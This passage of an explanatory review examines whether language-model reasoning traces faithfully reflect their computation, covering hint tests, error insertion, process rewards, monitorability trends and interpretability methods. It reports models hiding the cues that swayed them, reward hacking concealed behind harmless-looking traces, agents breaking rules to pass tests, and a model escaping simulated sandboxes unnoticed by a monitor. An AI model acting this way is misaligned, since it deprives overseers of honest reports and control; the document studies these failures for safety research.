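They also changed the question but kept the rest of the problem the same. Among correct answers at 20 operations, the share of traces with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, mostly because the model kept working towards the quantity in the original question. The other 96% of traces contained no unneeded steps, which suggests that the model usually adapted to the new question, although they treat the increase as a failure.

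The Arizona State group tried to extend the maze results by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on ordinary text. They read the outcome as preliminary support because the model improved greatly after training on swapped traces, but it improved about as much after training on plans without traces. On depth-first mazes, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after swapped traces and 78.2% after plans alone. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, so the surprising part of the original result did not recur in this model.

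Applying these findings to the prose of frontier models requires a still larger inference, because these models have trained on vast amounts of human reasoning, their traces imitate no single algorithm, and their developers withhold the raw text. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), every researcher interviewed accepted that negative findings about smaller models may not always apply to the newest ones. The small experiments show that a model can produce correct answers with invalid traces even when it was trained only on valid traces and has no incentive to hide anything, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in GPT-6.2 Astra.

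### Whether traces are thoughts

Based on this work, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking", because those words encourage people to trust that text as a record of how the model reached the answer.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that training which rewards only the answer does not require the text before it to make sense. They add that a model trained on human writing will imitate human phrases, so these phrases are weak evidence of how it reasons. DeepSeek's researchers drew attention to an "aha moment" in R1's traces. A person who says "aha" may have had a sudden insight, but Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the only change for the model is one more token in its input.

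They speculate that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. On this account, some extra text makes the right answer to a given task more likely, and training teaches the model to produce such text, whether or not a person could follow it. In the Quanta Magazine article, Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The resulting recommendation is to check the solution rather than rely on the trace.

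Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a trace can have a readable meaning and deny only that it must have one. They also exclude tool calls from this claim. When an agent requests "drive A to B", the words must mean something outside the model, because a truck will move in response and may not be able to return.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees with this view. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and pointed to the published chain of thought behind its solution of the unit distance problem, a famous question in mathematics. The solution is an achievement, but the published text was a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of Codex, so it can't show whether the original chain of thought was valid.

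*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position. A language model produces each token in a separate round of computation, and the text so far carries its state from one round to the next. On this view, the tokens contribute to the computation, but their role in it need not match their meaning in English. This view fits the scrambled iGSM traces, which were unreadable as sentences but still contained the numbers.

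Other work gives more weight to the content of traces. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) favors the explanation that traces help because they contain useful facts and intermediate values, rather than because extra tokens give the model more rounds of computation. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned models on traces from different search algorithms and found that the choice of algorithm changed both accuracy and efficiency. Meaningless filler can replace a trace on some tasks that split into parallel parts, but Puduppully and colleagues note that it doesn't seem to replace ordinary step-by-step work.

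Kambhampati and colleagues are right that a trace isn't necessarily sound just because it reads well and ends in a correct answer. The stronger suggestion, that the trace's meaning makes little difference to performance, holds for some small maze models but fails on iGSM. Checking a trace's validity also can't establish whether the answer depends on the trace.

### Rewarding answers or steps

If training on answers alone leaves the reasoning unchecked, an obvious remedy is to reward good steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, defines the two kinds of reward. An *outcome reward* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* scores each step and adds the scores:

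*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ

The agent with the false belief about the closed road would get the full outcome reward for delivering the parcel. A process reward could penalize the false step.

The debate began with school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had people label errors in worked solutions. According to Puduppully and colleagues, training on outcomes and training on steps led to about the same number of wrong answers, but training on outcomes produced more right answers with wrong steps. Lightman and colleagues then showed in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that feedback on steps could improve performance on harder mathematics.

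Developers nevertheless largely chose to reward outcomes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 trained mainly on whether the answer was right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that this approach is attractive because, for many tasks, a good path is hard to demonstrate but a program can easily check the result, and the model can then discover its own paths.

Training with outcome rewards also reinforces lucky mistakes. *ContextRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that chose the right answer to a physics question although it had misread two repelling magnets as attracting. Luck is most likely when there are few possible answers. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) describes a puzzle about whether the number of ones among certain digits is odd or even. A model that looks at a wrong digit still gets the right answer half the time,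 and it then receives the same reward as if it had looked at the right digits.

A model may also learn to guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes science questions on which models found the answer by a shortcut instead of deriving it. The paper's conjecture is that models take shortcuts because guessing an answer and checking whether it fits earns more reward than giving up, and a correct guess receives the same reward as a correct derivation. Testing this would require a controlled training experiment.

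*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models trained on outcomes, such as DeepSeek-R1, gave correct answers to 80.1% of mathematics problems but correct reasoning for only 39.7%. The lower figure depends on how strictly the grader judged each step, because no program can check ordinary mathematical prose the way the iGSM checker checks iGSM solutions.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It counts a success only if the answer and the reasoning are both correct, and finds that outcome rewards increase such successes from early in training. The two findings are compatible because sound reasoning leads to right answers more often, so rewarding answers can favour it and still leave many flawed traces. The benefit should be smallest on tasks a model can solve without a trace. *Outcome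 Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found many such tasks, on which training could raise accuracy without shaping the trace.

Rewarding individual reasoning steps also has problems. The scores usually come from another trained model, which can be biased or open to gaming, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such scores can favour fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Its method gives priority to the outcome and uses the step scores only for relative comparisons, which improved results on several mathematics benchmarks. Training against bad reasoning in the trace can also teach a model to write acceptable text while it still misbehaves. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalties for bad reasoning led to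 reward hacking that the harmless-looking traces did not reveal.

A proof checker is harder to fool than a trained grader. *VeriLogic* (2026) has the model submit formal proofs within its trace and rewards the proofs that a program accepts, separately from the final answer, so a correct answer with a failed proof no longer earns the full reward. But the program checks only the proofs and the stated verdicts, so the model can still write false sentences in the surrounding prose.

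## Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can cite only true facts and still have nothing to do with why the agent made its choice. For example, the agent claims it took the direct road because it was the shortest, when it took whichever road came first on its list.

### What makes an explanation faithful

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the model's decision and correctly describes how those factors led to it. The explanation doesn't have to cover every internal operation, but replacing any of its steps with the opposite must change the answer, and the answer must depend on those steps rather than on something else.

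They also list logical soundness as a criterion, although they concede that it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately. Treating soundness and faithfulness separately is clearer. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 and 12. The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30. A model could answer in four ways.

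| | The written argument produced the answer | Something else produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | The model calculates a third side of 13, adds up the sides and answers 30 | The model remembers that this triangle has a perimeter of 30, then writes out the same calculation |
| Faulty argument | The model miscalculates the third side as 16, adds up the sides and answers 33 | A note in the prompt gives the total as 32, and the model copies it but writes "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" as if it had done the sum |

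The two sound answers look identical on the page, so a reader will find them equally *plausible*, meaning convincing. Anyone who checks the working will reject the answer of 33, but its explanation is faithful, so an engineer could use it to find out what went wrong.

Researchers often treat a plausible chain of thought as a faithful one. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's reasoning, either in their main method or in a claim about safety. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35.

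An explanation can also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose the delivery agent takes the direct road only when it is both the shortest and the first on the list, but explains only that it is the shortest. Distance did matter, so the stated reason is true. But a user who relied on the explanation would wrongly expect the agent to choose the same road when it was no longer first on the list.

### Before the action and after it

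A reasoning trace comes before the action, so it can help cause the action. For example, a sentence about a closed road can change which drive the agent requests. An explanation the model writes after the delivery can't have influenced the delivery, but it can still be accurate, for instance if the model can still read its earlier trace and that trace was faithful.

An evaluator can test a trace by editing its text and seeing whether the action changes. This doesn't work for an explanation written after the action, so the evaluator has to change something that might have influenced the choice, such as the order of the roads, and run the task again.

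A reasoning trace that comes before an answer didn't necessarily cause it. The model may settle on an answer as soon as it has read the prompt and then write a justification for it. In the philosophical paper *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst (2026) compares such text to a "press release issued after the decision".

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes this from two other ways a trace can mislead, and pairs each with a test.

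| How the trace misleads | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| It justifies an answer that the model had already settled on | Add a cue that changes the answer | The trace does not mention the cue |
| Writing it helps the model calculate, but the words do not describe the calculation | Shorten or alter the trace | The answer does not change in the way the words would imply |
| Its exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the trace but keep its meaning | The model does worse |

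No single test detects all three problems, so a good score on one of them says little about the others.

### Planting a hint

The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a note that "the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Check whether the text in those cases acknowledges that the cue played a part.

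Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they always put the correct multiple-choice option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even where it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead justified whichever answer it had led to.

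Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Other papers often quote a lower figure from the same study. For example, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) gives less than 20%. That figure describes many individual combinations of hint and model, while 25% and 39% are averages over all six kinds of hint.

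The disclosure rate depends heavily on which cases the evaluator counts. Suppose an agent plans 1,000 deliveries, each with four possible routes. The evaluator has the agent plan each delivery twice, the second time with a meaningless star next to one route.

| Choice without the star | Choice with the star | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The route that will get the star | Any route | 250 |
| Another route | The starred route | 300 |
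| Another route | The same route as before | 410 |
| Another route | A different route without a star | 40 |

Suppose the agent's explanations cite the star's influence in 75 of the 300 switches to the starred route. The disclosure rate is 75/300, or 25%. Dividing by all 1,000 jobs would give a misleadingly low 7.5%, because in most of those jobs the star changed nothing and there was no influence to disclose.

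Some of the 300 switches probably had nothing to do with the star. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and 40 jobs moved to the two other routes for no apparent reason, or about 20 to each. If about 20 jobs also moved to the starred route by chance, the star caused only about 280 switches, and the rate becomes 75/280, or 27%. The correction is small here but would be large if the star had little effect. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filtering method for OpenAI's tests that addresses cases in which noise dominates.

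The result also depends on who or what evaluates the explanations. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, cite a study by Young in which a keyword search gave a score of 74.4% and an LLM judge gave 69.7% on the same data. Switching between the two methods reversed the ranking of models.

If an explanation omits a cue, the rest of it may still be true. The star may have led the agent to look more closely at a route and notice that it avoids a toll. If the agent gives the toll as its reason, the explanation is incomplete, but the reason may be real. The evaluator could check by adding a toll to the starred route and seeing whether the agent still chooses it. Barez and colleagues cite a warning from Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. They treat an explanation that omits a shortcut as potentially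 useful, but are much more critical of one that presents a decision process the model didn't use.

Mentioning a cue does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. An agent that writes "I ignored the star" and then follows it has mentioned the cue but denied its influence. The test also covers only the cues that the evaluator thought of, so it could miss an agent that always reports following stars but never discloses that it favours the first route on the list.

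Results for newer models come mainly from the developers' own evaluations, and they are mixed. The LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* reproduces part of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document in which OpenAI describes how it tested the model. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less of it in the more powerful ones. Neither result gives a disclosure rate that can be compared with the 25% and 39% from 2025.

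### Cutting the trace short and inserting errors

Hint tests change the prompt, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) describes tests that change the trace itself. In a *truncation test*, the evaluator cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately. If the model answers 30 to the triangle question before it has written anything about the third side, it didn't need the rest of the text. In an *error-insertion test*, the evaluator alters a step, for example by changing the third side to 16, and lets the model continue. An answer of 33 suggests that the model used the altered step, while an answer of 30 shows that it didn't follow it.

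Šekrst reports that Lanham and colleagues found that models varied widely in how much they relied on the text, and that larger, more capable models seemed to rely on it less.

In September 2026, Jia and Mu used error insertion to study how this reliance changes with difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7 on a mathematics question, or insert a confident claim that a wrong option was correct on a multiple-choice question. The model could then return to the right answer without comment, point out the mistake and correct it, or follow the mistake to a wrong answer.

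They tested three small open models. The table shows the share of altered traces in which each model followed the error, with its ordinary accuracy on the same questions in brackets.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
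| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the questions they found harder. DeepSeek's model, which had learned from a model trained to reason, followed few errors on any of the sets, and the rate did not consistently rise with difficulty.

The rows aren't fully comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the school mathematics problems and words in the others. So they also altered numbers in a set of hard arithmetic problems, and Gemma followed 64.5% of those errors, compared with 3.9% in school mathematics. The size of the change made almost no difference. Within the exam questions, which all have the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called "global facts".

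Two people who checked a sample of the labels found the same trend, but less steep. In a random sample of the reasoning puzzles, they judged that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. Their figures were 15% for the exam questions and zero for school mathematics. Most of the disagreement was over puzzles whose answers are words or letters, which the scoring program sometimes misread. The labels were even less reliable at distinguishing silent corrections from open ones. The share of silent corrections among traces that did not follow the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions.

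Jia and Mu call a trace that the model can ignore "decorative". Their conclusion that such a trace gives a monitor no signal goes too far. A model that returns to 30 after someone plants a false step may have redone an easy sum, and its original text could still have described the calculation accurately. As they acknowledge elsewhere, their test measures whether the text influences the answer, not whether it reflects the computation behind the answer. Establishing whether it does requires evidence from inside the model.

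They also worry that on hard tasks the model will follow a wrong step before a monitor can intervene. This is a danger for a model that only writes an answer, but an agent acts through a harness, which can hold back a tool call until a monitor has read the trace. The same experiment shows another risk for agents. A false statement in a retrieved document or a tool's output enters the model's input much as the planted errors did, and the agent may be most likely to follow it when the task is hard.

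Planted errors are artificial, so Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure hidden reliance in traces that they leave as the model wrote them. For each step, they identify the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then measure how strongly the model's prediction of the step depends on that set and how strongly it depends on the other earlier steps:

*D* = *D*₁ + *D*₂

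*D*₂ is the dependence on the steps that support the conclusion and *D*₁ is the dependence on everything else, so *D*₁/*D* is the unfaithful share. Suppose the delivery agent writes, "The direct road is first on the list. It is 10 kilometres long. The road through C is 14. I'll take the direct road." The decision follows from the two distances. If removing the first sentence makes the decision much less likely, the agent was relying on the road's position in the list in a way its argument doesn't show.

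Liu and colleagues found that unfaithfulness in reaching the answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was right. An evaluator therefore can't test accuracy instead of faithfulness. Liu and colleagues' calculation also treats the prompt as fixed, so if the order of the roads influenced the agent directly from the prompt and never appeared in the trace, *D*₁ would not include that influence.

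### When a model has to write its reasoning down

There is a good argument that traces are more trustworthy on the tasks that matter most. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation between one token and the next, so it has to write down intermediate results when a task needs a long chain of calculations. An agent working out a complicated way to deceive its user would therefore have to do part of the work in the text, where a monitor could see it.

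Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this kind of monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions might damage it. Emmons and colleagues defended the argument from necessity more directly in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The results for Gemma and Llama also fit this argument, since both models depended more on the text when the questions were harder for them.

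The argument establishes that the text must carry information the model needs, but not that a person can read it. The scrambled traces helped the small iGSM models even though no checker could follow them. Davies and Bearman point to a milder case. A recent OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from the agents' chains of thought, presumably because many readers would not have understood the originals.

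A model may also need to write out its reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) replaces the division into necessary and unnecessary traces with several levels of necessity. It also separates questions about *process*, such as which steps the model took, from questions about *influence*, or why it gave a certain answer. An agent planning a round of fifty deliveries may have to write down hundreds of distances, but it needs no calculation to favour the first of two equally long rounds. A monitor could learn from the trace how the agent added up the distances and still find no sign of that preference.

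Models can also do a growing amount of work without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report on the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

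One of these tests used mathematics problems that the models had to solve without writing out any steps. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. The increase is too large to dismiss, although these times are estimates of difficulty and competition mathematics may not represent other kinds of thinking.

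OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower *perplexity* after their initial training reason better without writing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A post by draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026), collects further evidence for the same correlation. Lowering perplexity is one of developers' main goals, so on this evidence they will make models less dependent on written reasoning even if nobody intends it.

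A model's design can have the same effect. According to press reports that OpenAI has not fully confirmed, Astra is a *looped transformer*, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before producing each token. OpenAI also found that some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps.

These findings limit the argument from necessity but do not refute it, because an agent on a long task still has to write down much of its work. But deciding whether to edit a delivery record takes far less thought than 40 minutes of competition mathematics, and a model that can do that mathematics silently does not need to put the decision into words. The argument is therefore weakest when the hidden decision is simple, as it is in most cases where agents have broken rules to pass a test.

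A related worry is that models may learn to control what their reasoning traces contain. 凤凰网 reports that when AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. Its researchers call control and silent reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can leave something out when told to may never do so otherwise, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

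Monitors with access only to an agent's actions do not adequately replace the trace. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes under such a monitor. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of the runs.

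### Scoring only the correct answers

Many evaluations of faithfulness leave out the questions that the model answered wrongly. Pan and Pan show that leaving them out can change the result, though it may seem harmless because a wrong answer already shows that the model made some mistake.

The test used arithmetic problems made of linked operations. After an edit, a program can work out the new correct answer, and a model passes if its own answer changes to match.

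| Original answer | Problems | Passed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong | 20 | 8 |

The model passed on 68 of the 100 problems, or 68%. An evaluator who looked only at the problems with right answers would report 60 out of 80, or 75%. Pan and Pan give an exact formula for this gap:

Δ = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)

*A* is 1 if the model passed after the edit and 0 otherwise, and *C* is 1 if its original answer was right and 0 otherwise. Their covariance, which measures how much the two vary together, is 0.60 − 0.68 × 0.80 = 0.056. Dividing it by 0.80 gives 0.07, the 7-point gap. If right answers and passes were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and the filter would do no harm.

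In the researchers' main experiment, which used 1,000 problems and the model GLM-5.3, the gap was 7.4 points. It was positive for all four model deployments they tested. Difficulty accounts for part of the gap, because more operations in a problem make both a right answer and a correct response to the edit less likely. Differences in the number of operations were associated with about 43% of the gap for GLM-5.3, and the researchers don't claim to know what caused the rest. They also show mathematically that the filter could reverse the ranking of two models if some right answers came from shortcuts. This remains a prediction, because they detected no shortcuts in their main experiments.

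Jia and Mu's study used a filter of this kind, keeping only the 7,691 questions out of 11,390 that Gemma had answered correctly in several steps. They argue that their main comparisons still hold because they applied the filter at every level of difficulty. That is a reasonable defence of the trend, but the percentages describe only questions that the model could already answer.

Correcting those percentages by 7.4 points would be a mistake, because the two studies count different things. Jia and Mu count a model as following its trace when a planted error leads it to a wrong answer, which happens more often on hard problems. Pan and Pan require the model to reach the exact new answer after an edit, which happens less often on hard problems. As tasks get harder, the same model could therefore look more responsive to its trace on Jia and Mu's measure and less responsive on Pan and Pan's.

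Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace when a program can supply the right answer after an edit. Most tasks in ordinary language have no such program, so for those tasks they ask evaluators to state which answers they included and to give both scores if they can estimate both.

### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information: whether qualified outsiders can see the raw traces and relevant details of the model's design, how readable the traces are, how faithful they are, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitors, and how much better a monitor does when it sees the trace as well as the actions. No company reports all five, but each has been reported by at least one of them, so cost or secrecy can't fully explain the gaps.

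None of the companies publishes results from a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both report some, but they define and measure faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind does not systematically include such tests in its safety reports, although its researchers have published separate studies of faithfulness. All three companies compare monitors that can read the trace with monitors that see only actions, but they use different tasks and measures, so a customer can't tell from the published numbers whose traces are the most informative.

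The companies also report different findings on how much control models have over their traces. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control than two of its predecessors, and Anthropic found a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for trace length.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a trace is faithful, because every test requires the original text, which developers normally withhold. They do share it in some cases, such as when several developers gave the non-profit evaluator METR raw chains of thought for a pilot risk assessment. Details of a model's design are even more sensitive. Anthropic has said that these details are especially likely to leak, but that it would generally try to share them with evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk.

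Davies and Bearman hope that regular disclosure would make it embarrassing for a company to let its models' traces become less informative. Astra is an early test of that idea. OpenAI openly reported the decline in Astra's monitorability and drew heavy criticism for it, but released the model anyway.

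## Comparing an explanation with the model's internal computation

Hint tests and edited traces show how an agent's behaviour changes when an evaluator changes the text. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also examine the computation that led the delivery agent to choose the direct road.

### Finding a concept and removing it

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers for that token, called *activations*. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, each list has 3,584 numbers. These numbers are intermediate results of the computation that produces the model's answer, but people can't interpret them directly.

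Researchers look for patterns in a model's activations that correspond to a concept. For example, an evaluator could collect many delivery jobs in which the direct road is listed first and many in which it isn't, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, called a *direction*, represents "the direct road is first". Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to detect the concept from activations. *Sparse autoencoders* and *transcoders* are auxiliary networks that find patterns without a predefined list of concepts. They rewrite the activations as a combination of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

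Finding a concept shows only that the information is there. The delivery agent has read both the order of the roads and their lengths, so a probe could probably find both, whichever one decided the matter. To test influence, the evaluator removes the concept and lets the model finish. If *h* is the list of activations and *c* is the direction, she replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − λ*c*

where λ sets how much of the concept to remove. The effect is the drop in the probability of the original choice:

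Δ*p* = *p*(choice given *h*) − *p*(choice given *h*′)

Suppose the agent chooses the direct road with probability 0.90. Removing the direction for "first on the list" from its activations lowers this by 0.55, to 0.35, while removing the direction for "shortest" lowers it by only 0.02, to 0.88. This counts against the agent's explanation that it chose the road for its length. The evaluator also needs a control, because any crude damage to the activations might change the choice. She can remove a random direction of the same size and check that the probability stays near 0.90.

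### A sum and the method given for it

The best-known comparison of this kind is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

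To see what the model had done, the researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features to imitate part of it, then traced which features had raised the activity of which others. They found two main paths running in parallel.

| Path | What its features respond to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

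Of the numbers within five of 92, only 95 ends in 5, so the two results together give the answer.

Because the transcoder only imitates the model, the researchers had to test these paths in the model itself. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, reports that suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98. The answer stayed about the same size, but its last digit became that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same logic it should have given 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

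The explanation described a correct way to add the numbers, but it only partly matched the model's computation. The model did combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5, but Lindsey and colleagues found no counterpart to the carried 1 or the separate sum of the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through whatever internal changes made its answers more accurate, with nothing to make the two agree.

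In another case, the mismatch affected the answer. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, by 5. They added that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Features for the suggested 4 and for dividing by 5 led to the 0.8, and suppressing them moved the model away from it. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer, but its trace presented the 0.8 as the result of a calculation. A hint test would have shown that the suggestion influenced the answer, but the internal evidence also shows how. By contrast, when a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's features did the calculation that its trace described.

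### NeuroFaith

Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because their method worked on them. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, offer a procedure that can score explanations in bulk:

1. Another language model reads the explanation and extracts the concepts it cites.
2. The researchers look for each concept in the activations or measure what happens when they remove it.
3. The score is the share of cited concepts that pass.

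They first applied it to two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The intermediate step is Ingmar Bergman, and the answer is Sweden. The models answered first and explained afterwards. The researchers then used Patchscopes, a technique that uses a language model to put activations into words, to check whether the person or thing named in the explanation had been represented in the model's activations while it was answering.

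The last three columns cover only the questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanation names the correct middle step | Correct middle step found inside | Middle step named in the explanation found inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
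| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

All four models named the correct middle step more often than the researchers could find it in the models' internal computation. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes took a shortcut, such as a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden, and added the director's name afterwards. That is plausible, but Patchscopes may also have missed some names, especially because the researchers searched only the part of the network where earlier work had found such steps.

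This version of the test doesn't remove anything. Here, Bhan and colleagues call an explanation faithful if the person it names was detectable in the activations, which is a weaker condition than that person having influenced the answer.

Their second version does test influence. The models sorted news articles and legal provisions into categories and explained their choices. The researchers gradually removed each cited concept, from λ = 0 to λ = 1, and fitted a straight line to the probability of the chosen category. A concept could pass only if the slope was statistically significant. Among correct answers, between 53% and 96% of the cited concepts passed, depending on the model and the dataset. Larger models did not always score higher. On the news articles, Gemma-2-9B scored 96% and Gemma-2-27B scored 74%. These figures cover only explanations whose concepts a simple classifier could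 detect in the activations, so the rate for all explanations could differ.

### Presence and influence

NeuroFaith measured presence on one task and influence on another, so it doesn't show how well presence predicts influence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured both on the same questions. They had five open models answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify the features active in each run at the moment of answering. They counted the features that the two runs shared, then removed them from the direct run and measured Δ*p*.

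The table gives averages over all layers for two of the models.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B: features shared | Qwen3-8B: Δ*p* | Llama-3.1-8B: features shared | Llama-3.1-8B: Δ*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51% | 0.92 | 71% | 0.37 |
| OpenbookQA (science facts) | 50% | 0.80 | 68% | 0.28 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 61% | 0.64 | 75% | 0.15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 33% | 0.17 | 50% | 0.04 |

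Llama's two runs shared more of their features than Qwen's on every set, yet removing the shared features had less effect. The comparison between models is rough because their autoencoders differ and Δ*p* can't exceed the probability the model originally gave its answer. But overlap also predicted the effect poorly from one question to the next. Among questions with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance.

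The researchers ran four controls:

- Removing the same number of random features that were active in only one of the two runs had almost no effect.
- Taking the random features only from the direct run gave the same result.
- So did choosing them to match the size of the original change.
- Removing extra features from the direct run on top of the shared ones added almost nothing.

They also checked that the effect didn't come from features that merely represent the answer's letter. When they left those features in place, 99.7% of the effect remained.

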